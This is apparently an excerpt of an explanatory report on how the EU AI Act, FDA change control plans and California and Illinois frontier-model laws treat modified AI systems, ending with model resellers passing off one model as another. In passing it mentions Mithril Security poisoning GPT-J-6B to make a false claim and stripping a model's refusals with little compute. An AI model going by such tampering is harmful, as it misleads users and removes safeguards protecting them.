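The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems. According to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*, a system can be high-risk if it is a product that EU safety law requires an outside body to check, as with many medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk if its maker intends it for a listed use in one of eight areas, such as employment or education.

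Before selling such a system, its provider (generally the company that develops it or has it developed) must complete a conformity assessment to establish whether the system meets requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Some providers carry out the assessment themselves, while others need an outside body to do it.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). AI in regulated products, including medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

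Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, sets out the test for a changed system. A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that does at least one of two things:

- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements;
- it modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

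*Article 43.4*, as worded on myctrl.tools, requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with its current user and nobody sells it again.

The Act's explanatory text sets a slightly lower threshold than its definition. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a new assessment is appropriate whenever a change "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system. The definition requires an actual effect. A recital helps courts interpret a law but can't override it, so a provider could argue that a possible effect is not enough.

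Schnurr points to the Commission's general guide to product rules, under which a manufacturer reassessing a modified product need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect. With a language model, it is hard to know which aspects a modification will affect. For example, Anthropic instructed Claude Code to keep its answers short, which was a change in style, but it made the model worse at programming.

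### Changes foreseen in advance

A provider can avoid a new assessment by describing a change in the first one. For systems that keep learning after release, the Act doesn't count changes in performance as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. The general definition of a substantial change excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned, whether or not the system learns.

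It is unclear how specific the plan must be. A provider could write that it will lower the numerical precision to a stated level if accuracy stays above a stated figure, or that it will "update the model from time to time", which would cover almost anything. Schnurr observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider that assesses its own system also judges whether its plan is good enough.

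In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr suggests that the guidelines list the kinds of change that could alter a system's risks, including fine-tuning, revised system prompts that unlock new abilities, reconfigured filters and transfers of control. His paper belongs to a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, and these companies would benefit from clear and narrow rules. The list is still sensible, because it covers most of the layers behind a system's name.

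A good plan for changing one product can also leave other products unprotected. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses software that scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second system uses those scores to set its alarms on the ward. The company that makes the scoring software recalibrates the scores under a plan it declared in advance, so it probably needs no new assessment. The alarms may now go off too early or too late, even though the alarm system itself has not changed.

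The Act also determines who has to do the work. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that a firm can become the provider by substantially modifying somebody else's high-risk system, using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, or putting its own name or trade mark on another provider's high-risk system. A reseller that sells a high-risk system under its own brand therefore can't leave all the legal duties with the original maker.

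### General-purpose models

Companies that supply general-purpose models, such as GPT or Claude, have had separate duties since August 2025. Under the Commission's guidelines, later training by the same company does not create a new model. As a rule of thumb, a different company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself if its changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

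The computing power used to modify a model is easy to count but a poor measure of how much the model's behaviour has changed. Mithril Security needed hardly any to make GPT-J-6B say that Yuri Gagarin had been on the moon, and a company could remove a model's refusals with far less than a third of the computing power used to train it. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has examined measuring the change in behaviour instead, and using the result to help decide whether a modified model counts as a new one.

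The code of practice for general-purpose models is based on risk instead. Signatories that develop the most powerful models promise to update a model's safety report when they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold, for example after further training or when the model gains new tools. They also generally promise to update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. The code is voluntary, and the developer is the first to judge whether its old conclusions still hold.

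### Change control plans for US medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for planned changes. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer generally needs a new application if a software change could significantly alter a device's safety or effectiveness. That would be slow and expensive for a manufacturer that retrains its product every few months.

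The manufacturer can therefore submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts:

1. A description of the changes the manufacturer plans to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and introducing them. Mondaq's *FDA's Final Guidance Provides Practical Approach for AI-Enabled Devices Implementing Post-Market Modifications* adds that it must cover, for each change, how the company will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate performance and carry out the update.
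3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including their effect on the whole device.

If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without applying again for each one. The FDA first finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, and the current version dates from August 2025. The guidance makes recommendations, and manufacturers can already use such plans.

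An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. Its maker submitted a plan for future changes along with the software, which the FDA authorised in February 2020.

The main difference from the EU's exemption is that the FDA always reviews the plan before the manufacturer can use it. A manufacturer that wrote "we will update the model from time to time" would have to persuade a reviewer that this was safe. But the agency does not review every later update, so it relies on the manufacturer to run the promised tests and hold back a change that fails them.

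### Reports and audits in California and Illinois

California and Illinois regulate the developers of the most powerful models. Their laws deal with catastrophic risks, such as an attack or loss of control that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in effect since 1 January 2026, covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer.

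A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must state the model's release date, intended uses and any general restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

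The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it decides when a modification is big enough to require a new report. Two developers could therefore make the same change and lawfully reach different answers. When Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5's hidden limit with a visible fallback, its own framework was the only place to check whether the change required a new report.

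This arrangement has some advantages. Legislators would struggle to write a definition that still made sense after two years of technical change, and a developer that ignores its own published framework breaks the law. But a company can comply fully even if it sets a high threshold.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses almost the same wording for reports on modified models. It also requires annual independent audits of large developers from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such requirement in the United States. California had considered requiring audits from 2030, but the bill's supporters dropped them to meet objections, according to the California State Assembly's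 analysis of the bill.

The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has followed the rules, including its own framework, but doesn't have to test any model. If a developer made 40 changes to its models during the year and published a report on only two of them, the auditor can ask why each of the other 38 did not need one and can demand the unredacted documents. The public gets a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of the developer receiving it.

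An audit like this can provide good evidence about how a company handles changes, but very little about the model customers are using. If 2% of configurations silently change each week, the rough rate used earlier, only about 35% would last from one annual audit to the next (0.98^52). A perfect audit in January would make it more likely that the developer properly assessed a model released in June, but it couldn't show that the model is safe.

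From 1 January 2027, Illinois also requires large developers to file a statement naming themselves and their main owners. They must renew it every year, after any material change to its contents, and whenever a frontier model changes owners, whereas buyers of a used ERC-8004 identity have no such duty.

### Three changes to a hospital assistant

Suppose that in 2029 a vendor sells an assistant that reads patients' records and recommends drug doses. The vendor rents the assistant's base model from a large American developer. The assistant is a medical device that needs an outside conformity assessment in Europe. It has passed that assessment, and the FDA has authorised it. The vendor then makes three changes, one at a time.

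| Rule | New system prompt | Lower numerical precision | New base model, same product name |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | New assessment if the purpose changes or compliance suffers | New assessment if compliance suffers | New assessment likely, unless the first one foresaw the change |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | No new duty for the vendor | No new duty for the vendor | No new duty for the vendor |
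| FDA | New application if safety or effectiveness could change significantly, unless a plan covers it | Same test, but easy to plan for | New application likely, and hard to plan for |
| California and Illinois | No report | Report only if the model's developer makes the change and counts it as substantial | No report from the vendor |

The European entries are based on the law as it stands. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would simplify the medical device rules and amend the list of product laws on which the AI Act relies.

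Doctors complain that the answers are too long, so the vendor adds an instruction to the system prompt to keep them under 50 words. The intended purpose is the same, but a shorter answer might leave out a warning about the patient's kidneys. Under the Act's definition, the vendor needs a new assessment only if the instruction actually affects compliance, for example by making the assistant less accurate. Under the looser wording of the recital, the possibility of such an effect might be enough.

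Adding a prompt instruction to recommend which patients could go home would be a clearer case, because it would change the assistant's intended purpose. If the hospital added it without the vendor, the hospital could become the provider and have to arrange the assessment.

The vendor halves the model's numerical precision to save money. The purpose and the wording of the prompt stay the same, so whether the law requires a re-evaluation depends on whether the assistant gets worse. The vendor has to test the assistant to find out, which is in effect a re-evaluation.

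A small test may not show whether performance has changed. Suppose the assistant recommended the right dose in 94% of 500 cases before the change and in 92% of 500 different cases afterwards. If its accuracy had not changed, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 94% to 92%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the vendor would need about 2,500 cases in each test. Running the same cases through both versions would reduce that number. Neither the definition nor the recital specifies how thoroughly a provider must test.

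A change control plan works well here. Before authorisation, the vendor can specify the lower precision, the number of test cases and the largest acceptable drop in performance. The FDA can then judge whether 500 cases are enough.

Replacing a product's base model with a cheaper one from another developer, while keeping the product's name, is the change most likely to invalidate the old evaluation. Yet Schnurr treats a similar swap as an open question under the AI Act, because the vendor might have foreseen it in the first assessment. A plan to adopt "any newer model that scores at least 94%" would let the vendor use a model that did not exist at the time of the assessment under a product name that had passed. The FDA's reviewers would probably want a more detailed plan, and Mondaq reports that the agency encourages manufacturers to ask early whether a plan's scope is appropriate.

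The American state laws would not help the hospital much. If the new base model is a frontier model, its developer should have published a report at release, but that report covers catastrophic risks, not drug doses. If the new model is below the computing threshold, the laws require no report. That makes sense for laws about catastrophes, but it means that a downgrade to a small, cheap model gets less scrutiny than an upgrade.

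A fourth possibility is that the developer quietly alters the base model while the vendor changes nothing. A new assessment of the vendor's product may then be due, but nobody who could start one knows that the product has changed. The vendor would therefore need a contract that requires the developer to give notice of changes, as well as its own regular tests.

### Selling one model under another's name

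General consumer law covers misnamed models without mentioning AI. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. A false claim counts as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decision, and the regulator doesn't have to prove the seller meant to deceive anyone. EU law also prohibits traders from misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics. A hospital is not a consumer under that law, so it would have to rely mainly on its contract.

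A reseller that charges for GPT-5 and delivers a small open model has misrepresented the main characteristic of its product. In the United States, an honest mistake about a supplier would not necessarily be a defence. Running the model at lower precision is a harder case, because the provider can argue that the weights are still those of the named model. The customer would have to show that the difference was large enough to matter.

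The hospital vendor might not break consumer law by changing the base model, since the product's name never specified one. Its legal position would be much weaker if it kept advertising the old model's 94% accuracy, because it would then be making a false claim about the test result.

There is no well-known case in which a regulator has punished a company for selling one language model as another. Such cases would probably be difficult, because in the CISPA audit of shadow APIs most of the sellers had no verifiable identity and the model fingerprints were not conclusive. Once it had found the company, a regulator with the power to demand records could get much better evidence than an outside researcher.

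California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, unless the statements were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. Illinois has the same rule, and large developers there face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that knowingly published one version's safety results as evidence about a more dangerous version could break this rule. The rule would not cover a coding score misused in the same way, because it is limited to catastrophic risk.
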